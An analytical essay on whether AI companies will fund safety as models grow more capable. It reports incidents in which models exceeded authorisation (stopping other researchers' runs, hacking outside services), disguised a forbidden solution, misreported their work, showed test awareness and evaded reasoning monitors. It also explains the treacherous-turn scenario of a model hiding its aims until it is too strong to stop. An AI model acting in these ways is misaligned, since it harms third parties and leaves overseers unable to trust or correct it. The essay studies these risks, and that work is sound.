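In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model to date by a significant margin, but that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote places.

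Its reasons were much the same for the model. A more capable model can do more damage if it misbehaves, especially one so good at cybersecurity. It often works in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more freedom and watch it less. This last effect counts against the by-product argument, since the same reliability makes the model sell.

Misbehaviour was very rare. Attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. Attempts to get round restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of its responses during internal use, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. Even so, Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. A researcher asked one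 of these versions to stop a single test run, and it also stopped everyone else's similar runs, despite warnings to be careful. Another found an answer by a forbidden method and reasoned that its final submission should not look too accurate. Anthropic had tested the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use.

A small calculation shows how fewer misdeeds per task can go with more harm overall. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company notes that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Multiply those two chances by the number of tasks and by the average damage, and the result is the expected harm. These figures are invented:

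| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a year | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Harmful attempts per 100,000 tasks | 10 | 2 |
| Harmful attempts in a year | 100 | 60 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 20% |
| Successful attempts | 10 | 12 |
| Average damage from each | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm in a year | $10,000 | $60,000 |

The new model attempts something harmful a fifth as often per task. People give it three times as many tasks, so it still makes fewer harmful attempts in total, but each attempt is twice as likely to succeed and each success does five times the damage. The increases in tasks, success rate and damage multiply expected harm by 30, and the lower rate of attempts divides it by 5, so expected harm is six times higher. To keep expected harm level, the rate of harmful attempts per task would have to fall thirtyfold.

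The company's customers might still be right to switch. Harm per task has risen only from one cent to two, and the new model may do far more useful work. Customers would have little reason to demand the missing improvement, particularly if the damage falls on somebody else. The company can also bring the total down without improving the model's behaviour, by limiting what the model can reach or catching more attempts, but this takes deliberate safety work that making the model more useful doesn't accomplish.

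Anthropic's overall risk ratings moved in the same direction. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February 2026. In April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a similar rating for Opus 5 in July. The company raised its estimate to "low" in August, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported, and gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating in September.

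Anthropic said it had become less certain after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity tests, so the August change was not a finding that the models had got worse. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in the company's own behavioural tests, yet it has the higher risk rating. These ratings are also judgements expressed in words by the company that sells the models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's "very low" rating for a different danger, AI automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that rating.

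### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned whether better behaviour is a sign that AI is becoming safer. He imagined years in which smarter machines have fewer accidents, until everybody concludes that smarter means safer. Developers then build a system whose aims differ from their own. While it is weak, it cooperates because misbehaving would get it shut down or retrained. Once it is too strong to be stopped, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Bostrom called this change the *treacherous turn*. Cooperation in his story is an instrumental goal, much like the coffee robot's interest in its off switch. If he is right, people would see the same steady improvement from a well-meaning system and from one that was waiting to pursue different aims.

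An obvious objection to Bostrom's argument is that it is very hard to test. If a hostile system would also behave well, no amount of good behaviour can clear a model of suspicion, and its developer could never earn anyone's trust. The same reasoning would rule out trusting a new babysitter. Bostrom's argument also doesn't establish that any real system is hiding hostile aims until it can act on them. Such a system would need aims that reach well beyond its present task, an understanding of its own position, and enough skill to hide both without making a mistake.

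That need for skill gives people something to test. Suppose someone starts with a 5% suspicion that a model is hiding other aims. Suppose too that an honest model never does anything incriminating, and that a hiding one slips on 1 occasion in 100. The chance that the hiding model gets through 500 separate occasions without a slip is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. After 500 clean occasions, the suspicion falls to

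(0.05 × 0.0066) / (0.05 × 0.0066 + 0.95) ≈ 0.03%

If the hiding model slips only once in 100,000 occasions, the same clean record leaves the probability of hiding at almost 5%. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against clumsy hiding but nearly worthless as evidence against skilful hiding.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about its earlier models. It believes that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors could not have hidden coherent aims of their own across so much use, so the absence of warning signs counts in their favour. It accepts that a model could in principle behave well for months only to avoid being caught, but thinks it very unlikely that models of that strength would do so without an earlier failure revealing it. It puts less weight on this argument for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than before.

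Researchers can also look for signs of concealment in a model's internal activity, the pattern of numbers inside the network while it works, which doesn't depend on what the model chooses to show. When Anthropic did this with the Mythos Preview incidents, it found signs of rule-breaking and concealment even where the model's written reasoning contained nothing clearly incriminating. The same kind of analysis suggested that in about 29% of test transcripts, the model privately considered whether it was being tested (see "Can people check systems more capable than they are?"). So the model sometimes knew it was breaking rules, but Anthropic is fairly confident that it was trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means and had no separate plan, which makes this a different kind of bad conduct from the one Bostrom described.

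Anthropic has also deliberately trained misaligned models, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. However, it used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and has limited confidence that the result applies to a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

Finally, developers can measure how well a model hides things when asked to, which helps them judge how far to trust its clean record. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Good behaviour from Mythos 5.1 is therefore less reassuring than the same behaviour from a model that is worse at hiding things, though the ability itself isn't evidence of bad intent.

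## Will companies pay for safety while they compete?

Monitoring that catches rare misbehaviour costs money, and customers seldom see it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power it needs at roughly a fifth of that used to run the monitored models. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power for its next model, or charge less. Even a company that sincerely wants safety therefore has to decide how much to spend on it.

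### Reasons to pay

Companies have good reasons to pay for a lot of safety. A company whose agent wipes a client's backups loses the client, and a public failure can embarrass a whole industry. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that quickly learned from its users to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, thinks Tay's failure helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop the training methods that now suppress such behaviour. Nielsen is a scientist who wrote a book on neural networks and attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015.

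The risk of lawsuits and investigations also gives companies a reason to pay for safety. Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of those organisations might want compensation.

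Employees can also push a company toward safety, because skilled researchers are scarce and some of them care a great deal about it. In an earlier essay, *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Nielsen (2025) says that many prominent people who worry about extinction have given up fortunes to do merely well-paid safety work. A company that wants to hire such people has to take their worries seriously. But Nielsen also suspects that people who do safety work at a big AI company tend to end up believing roughly what suits the market.

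Finally, executives would not be spared if AI caused a catastrophe. Nielsen, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, doesn't think people who dismiss it are simply greedy. He points out that they have far more interest in staying alive than in making money.

### Safety that customers notice

Nielsen's main contribution is to explain which kinds of safety these motives will produce. He argues that markets supply safety well when the customer is harmed by a failure and notices it immediately. For example, someone who gets an electric shock from a toaster is unlikely to buy another from the same firm. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or falls on other people, as with a polluted river.

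The deputy head of safety at a major airline once told Nielsen that, if he could, he would turn the passenger seats to face backwards. This would be very slightly safer, but passengers hate it, so airlines don't do it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how well the market works in aviation, since the best remaining improvement was so small. That seems right, though it also shows that passengers get only as much safety as they are willing to put up with.

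If the network agent described earlier deletes a customer's backups, the customer complains and the company fixes the problem. If it quietly breaks into another firm's server to finish a job sooner, the customer benefits and the other firm is harmed. If something it discovers helps a stranger make a weapon five years later, people may never connect the weapon to the discovery.

Nielsen believes that nearly all the alignment work at AI companies also serves their business goals, because it makes models do what customers want and keeps governments and journalists happy. He thinks this work therefore makes AI sell better and advance faster, which brings forward dangerous discoveries that no well-behaved model can undo. He compares an aligned AI to a safe match. Societies controlled fire with building materials, fire codes and alarms rather than by redesigning matches, and by 2014 the United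 States was spending over $300 billion a year on these measures. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to build the equivalent for AI.

In June 2025, after a friend asked him for the best critiques of his argument, Nielsen added one of his own to the 2025 essay. In it he also answers readers who wrongly thought he was against aligning AI at all. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer, who probably needs it to reach the Olympics but will do worse if she trains nothing else. His claim that alignment researchers have made extinction more likely is much harder to accept. It depends on whether their work has sped up dangerous discoveries more than it has prevented accidents, and nobody has measured either. Nielsen says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

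Courts and newspapers can also make a company suffer for harm it does to outsiders, which gives it a reason to pay for their safety. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the evaluation that went wrong, but the hack still hurt OpenAI badly because Hugging Face noticed it, found the source and made it public. This works only if people can trace the harm, and a company can't lose more than it is worth.

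Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. (These figures are invented, though Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.) The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If a delay costing $3 billion would remove the danger, it would benefit the world overall but leave the shareholders worse off, even if courts enforced liability perfectly.

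### A race with one winner

Competition can lead AI companies to spend too little on safety even though their executives want to stay alive, which should matter more to them than avoiding bankruptcy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows mathematically how this can happen.

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

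score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is then the chance that things go well. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance of a successful AI and a 30% chance of disaster. The precautions of the losing teams make no difference.

Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.6, and its only rival has a capability of 0.5 and takes no precautions, so the rival scores 0.5. The leader wins only if 0.6 − *s* is more than 0.5, so *s* must be below 0.1. That means accepting a risk of disaster of more than 90%.

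Even a leader that cares only about avoiding disaster should cut its precautions to just under 0.1. If it insists on total safety, it scores −0.4 and loses, and the reckless rival then causes a disaster for certain. People at AI companies often say that if they held back, somebody worse would get there first. In this example they would be right, but the world would still be in great danger.

The rival's recklessness depends on how much it minds losing, which the model also represents as a number, called enmity or *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, but at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster, so a team that is behind has nothing to lose by taking more risk.

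If everybody knows everybody's capability, the leader's safety level settles at

*s* = gap between the top two teams / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, this gives the 0.1 in the example. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.2. Its score is then 0.4, and the rival could beat that by dropping its own safety to just under 0.1, which would give it about a 0.1 chance of success. But if the rival holds back, the leader has a 0.2 chance of success, which the rival values at half as much as its own, and that also comes to 0.1. So the rival gains nothing by cutting corners. This resting point, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, is a *Nash equilibrium*.

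Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out the average risk when the teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and some maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes every version of the race safer. Setting µ to 1 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
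|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk everywhere in the table, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

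More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that knows it is just behind can see exactly what it would gain by cutting corners. With full enmity and a larger µ, knowing every team's capability is also more dangerous than knowing only one's own. With less enmity this can reverse, as in the right-hand half of the table.

These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues call the model simplified and say a better one might include fuzzy information, different levels of enmity between different teams, or a race that unfolds over time. The model also has bigger gaps. It covers one race with one winner, whereas real companies release a new AI model every few months. It assumes that precautions only slow a team down, although customers pay for some of them. It leaves out government. It also assumes that each team knows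 exactly how much safety its precautions provide, which removes the problem of verification.

The assumed level of enmity matters too. It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI would find a safe success by Anthropic as bad as the end of the world, or vice versa. If enmity is 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for total safety. But leads are often smaller, and the average risk in the public version is still about 10% with two teams and 22% with five. So a strong wish to survive reduces the risk a lot but doesn't eliminate it when the race is close.

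### Promises made in advance

A company under pressure can always find a reason to cut one more precaution. Safety frameworks are an attempt to decide in advance which safeguards are required at each measured level of capability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a cybersecurity threshold called High, which the company first applied to a model in February 2026, and a more severe one called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because it could do damage while the company is still training it.

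Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic also promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's safeguards.

Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy centres on publishing plans for future safeguards and reports on risk.

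This closely resembles the leader's rule in the race model, where the safety level depends on the gap. Anthropic's position makes sense on those terms, because a careful company that stops while a careless one is right behind it may only change who leads. OpenAI had made a similar exception in the 2025 edition of its framework, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

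But the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what anyone else did. Rivals could predict what Anthropic would do, and staff and journalists could tell whether it had kept its promise. A promise to pause only with a significant lead doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when the danger is greatest according to the model. The company also judges for itself how big its lead is.

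### Pauses that cost something

Companies held back more in 2026 than the race model would predict, although the revised policies alone might have led a sceptic to expect a bad year.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical. It had concluded this only the night before. OpenAI said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

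OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It described the "great cost and delays" to its research. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

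OpenAI also promised to extend its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented this as part of a wider tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the hack. Anthropic had similar trouble in its own cybersecurity tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

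When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also mistakenly slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI made its product more annoying for paying customers, mostly to protect other people. Nielsen's distinction, at least in its simple form, doesn't predict that.

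Later that month OpenAI held back a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model sometimes went beyond what people had authorised, carried on without asking, and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes one such trade-off. OpenAI wanted a model that wouldn't give up when a task got difficult, but a more persistent model was also more likely to do things it shouldn't.

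Shelving the model is good evidence of restraint, but it isn't the best evidence that companies will put safety first, because customers would have noticed the model's faults. A business that gives an agent a limited job wants it to stay within the limits and report honestly. The decision was therefore partly quality control, as we would expect from Garfinkel's argument about capability and goals. The limits on Astra's cyber skills are better evidence of a motive beyond pleasing customers.

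OpenAI paused training a second time, for 11 days, after a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defences and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with live internet access cut off. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company as calling this "the responsible approach" given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and security.

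Both training pauses followed a public failure or something close to one, so it is hard to tell whether foresight or embarrassment prompted them. They were also short, totaling 25 days. Still, a company that cared only about speed would have fixed the immediate problem without pausing training.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had a replacement ready on 17 November, 50 days after news of the shelved model. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra arrived days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that the two companies were competing fiercely for business customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. (A token is a short piece of text, and developers pay by the million.) It also claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

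OpenAI's system card, whose main findings Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less encouraging. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. It showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released publicly at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model can help build better AI, and OpenAI added its strongest safeguards yet.

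Seven weeks before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over honest reporting. Although OpenAI had just called honest reporting important, it released GPT-6.2 with a worse result on it than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. The system card makes that comparison with GPT-6 Astra rather than 6.1, so GPT-6.2 may well be much better than the model OpenAI rejected. Mowshowitz thinks that even unchanged scores amount to falling behind, because he expects models to become harder to test and their tasks to become more dangerous.

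OpenAI was at least open about all this, and somebody has to decide when a model is good enough. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its protections at each stage, from closed environments during research to defences against misuse after release. OpenAI delayed, improved the product and came back with a cheaper one, but the autumn's events include no case of a company giving up a lasting commercial advantage for safety.

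### Asking everyone to slow down

Companies that are afraid to slow down alone could slow down together. Anthropic called for industry-wide coordination on the pace of development on 31 August. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

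Armstrong and his co-authors would recognise this as an attempt to leave the Nash equilibrium. They recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. The evaluators could speed up the race if they revealed how close a rival was, because teams in the model often take bigger risks when they know more about each other's capability. But companies that want to keep an agreement have to check that the others are keeping it, and the paper concedes that secrecy gets in the way of trust. An evaluator who reports on a company's precautions but not its progress would avoid most of the problem.

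Leading companies that ask everyone to slow down may partly want to stay in the lead, but that doesn't make their proposal wrong. The greater difficulty is that others have to agree. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the Astra launch that shared standards and international coordination had to become a priority "now", but two months later OpenAI and Anthropic were competing as hard as ever.

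### Can the law close the gap?

A law that binds every company removes much of the reason to skimp on safety, because careful companies no longer lose out to careless ones. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes close to making it a legal duty to match safeguards to systems. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it.

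These duties were due to begin for most high-risk systems in August 2026. Days before, an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028. So even where lawmakers agreed that oversight should match capability, they had trouble meeting the timing condition.

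Article 14 also covers less than its wording suggests. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of what people use it for, such as hiring staff, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. The incidents that alarmed OpenAI in July and September happened during testing and training, before any customer was involved. Other parts of the Act require the makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't set such detailed requirements for human control.

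California took a different route with SB 53, which became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes a company's promises enforceable, which is better than trusting it to keep them. But a company can still weaken its promises if it publishes the revised framework and explains the change. The maximum penalty for a violation is also a tiny fraction of OpenAI's valuation.

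At the national level, Donald Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described it as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could still help, because a company finds it harder to fool itself or its rivals when an outsider has seen the test results. But a company that falls behind can leave the accord without a financial penalty, and developers in other countries never had to sign it.

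## How did boilers, aircraft, cars and reactors become safer?

Pinker and LeCun both expect engineers to make AI safer as they learn from accidents, as happened with earlier machines. They are largely right that those machines became safer, but the improvements usually took decades, and manufacturers seldom made them without outside pressure.

### Steamboats

A boiler is a closed iron vessel in which a fire turns water into steam, and it bursts if the pressure is too high for the metal. James Watt ran his engines at a low 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built high-pressure engines. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, tells the story in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay from the early 1990s that appears in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering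 Newsletter* (2021). Watt's refusal to build the dangerous engines didn't stop less skilled engineers from building them, which is a simple example of the coverage problem.

In America the new engines went into steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers tried to prevent explosions by fitting safety valves, which let out steam when the pressure rose too high, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions became more common anyway. Leveson says this was because engineers did not yet understand what went on inside a boiler and wrongly assumed that the people running it would be careful. Crews were badly trained, and they could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

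Few politicians wanted to regulate steamboat boilers. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a bill on them, said that nearly all owners were men of the highest integrity. He added that he always asked whether the machinery was in good order before he boarded, and that he had never been in an accident.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the government began by paying for research. After a boiler explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury gave money to the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. Its researchers experimented for five years and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in a hot boiler turned into hydrogen, which then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

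Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838. It required inspections, but the boat's owner paid the inspector $5 for each one, and the law did not specify what inspectors should look for. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but hardly anybody sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

The 1852 law was much tougher. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water under pressure stores little energy, so a weak boiler could fail this test without blowing up. The law also required a safety valve in a locked case, where the crew couldn't tamper with it, and let inspectors license engineers. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, considers one safety device that the Treasury introduced under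 the law a failure.

Langlois and colleagues are economists, and they wanted to know whether these laws worked. They compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance people travelled. Their yearly figures, grouped into three periods, give these results (a person-mile is one person travelling one mile):

| | 1825–29 | 1847–51 | 1856–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 38 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
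| Deaths per billion person-miles | 196 | 105 | 29 |
| Deaths per year | 18 | 163 | 80 |

Explosions per person-mile fell by 77% between the first two periods, with no effective law in force. Mechanics and boatbuilders achieved much of this reduction through small improvements. For example, boats had often exploded at the dock because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. In the years before 1852, many owners installed a "doctor" pump, which kept working at the dock.

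This is good evidence for the optimists, but travel grew so fast that yearly deaths still rose ninefold. Similarly, in the earlier calculation about AI agents, the better-behaved model did more harm, partly because people used it more.

The 1852 law seems to have helped too. From 1853 to 1860, the explosion rate averaged 63% below what Langlois and colleagues projected from the earlier trend. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. Pumps and gauges that were already spreading may deserve some of the credit, and they suggest that government research may have done more for safety than government rules. The worst disaster happened after the 1852 law, in 1865, when three boilers exploded on the steamship Sultana and more than 1,500 people died, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

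### Factories and their insurers

The 1852 law didn't cover factory boilers. Factory owners assumed that their boilers would explode and that they would lose one or two workers, according to HSB, founded in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The company sold insurance together with inspections, so it had to pay out when its inspectors missed a bad boiler. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reported that the inspectors examined 332 boilers in one February, 84 of them from the inside. The company also developed its own boiler standards, and Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* reports that a manufacturers' association later adopted them.

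But insurance doesn't help workers whose employer never buys it. Scientific American's 1869 article *Boiler Explosions* called for a law requiring systematic inspection and said it would not be difficult to draft. Most of the country waited much longer for such a law. Safeguards lagged as boilers became more powerful. Typical steam pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, and more than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s.

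In 1905 a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) then drafted rules that the state legislature endorsed, and in 1914 ASME published a full boiler code. Some manufacturers fought the code, and one engineer accused ASME of spreading propaganda for state control.

Britain began enforcing high standards for boilers in the late nineteenth century. Leveson reports that in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice the population. Engineers knew how to make much safer boilers by then, but most American states did not require them.

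### The lift brake

Leveson also describes a more hopeful approach, from the early days of electricity. Thomas Edison campaigned against high voltage, much as Watt had against high pressure. Elihu Thomson, another inventor, also thought high voltage was dangerous, but he promoted safety devices for it and argued that companies with the best devices would have a competitive advantage. His approach is very close to the matching claim, and Leveson considers it more practical than opposing a useful technology.

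Lifts fit Thomson's argument best. Hoists had carried goods for centuries, but riding on one was dangerous because the platform fell if the rope broke. In 1852 Elisha Otis, a mechanic in Yonkers, New York, attached a spring to the platform. The pull of the rope kept the spring bent. If the rope broke, the spring straightened and caught in toothed rails on either side. At an exhibition in 1854, Otis stood on a raised platform and had the rope cut. The platform dropped a few inches and stopped. In 1857 his company installed a passenger lift in a New York department store.

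The brake made the lift saleable, because without it Otis had little to offer passengers. Almost everything was in his favour: the people in danger were the ones riding in the lift, the danger was obvious, the brake was cheap, and anyone could watch it work. It is hard to think of an equivalent demonstration for an AI's good behaviour. Even for lifts, the brake solved only one problem. People also fell down open shafts, and American engineers didn't publish a national safety code until 1921.

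### Airliners

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. In January 1954, one broke up in the air near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC stopped its Comet flights, had suspected faults fixed, and resumed them in March without knowing the cause of the crash. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

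Investigators put a Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the cabin split. Each flight had stretched the metal slightly, and tiny cracks had grown where the stress was greatest, around openings in the cabin. De Havilland had tested for this kind of damage, but on a test section it had already put under much higher pressure, which had accidentally strengthened the weak spots. That section survived many thousands of simulated flights, whereas the two aircraft had lasted about 1,300 and 900. The designers were skilled, well-meaning and diligent, but their test gave a misleading result. Pinker overlooked this possibility in his 2019 argument.

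The investigators made their findings public, so de Havilland's competitors could learn from them. Aviation companies had already lobbied for the 1926 American law that let the government license pilots and certify aircraft, because they thought the public wouldn't trust flying otherwise. Certification requires a manufacturer to satisfy a regulator that a design is safe before the aircraft carries passengers. Governments tightened the system after disasters. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created a single federal agency for air safety.

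Arnold Barnett, a researcher at MIT, calculated that passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a commercial flight in 1968–77. By 2018–22 the chance had fallen by more than 97%, to 1 in 13.7 million, even though that period includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes (see "Why do organisations with safety rules still have disasters?").

### Cars

Carmakers knew how to protect people long before they routinely did so. Ford offered seat belts as an optional extra in 1956. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let its rivals use the patent. Most American manufacturers still preferred to sell cars on style and power.

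In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety features they already had. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in September 1966, and new cars had to have seat belts from 1968. By then, traffic accidents had killed more than 1.5 million Americans.

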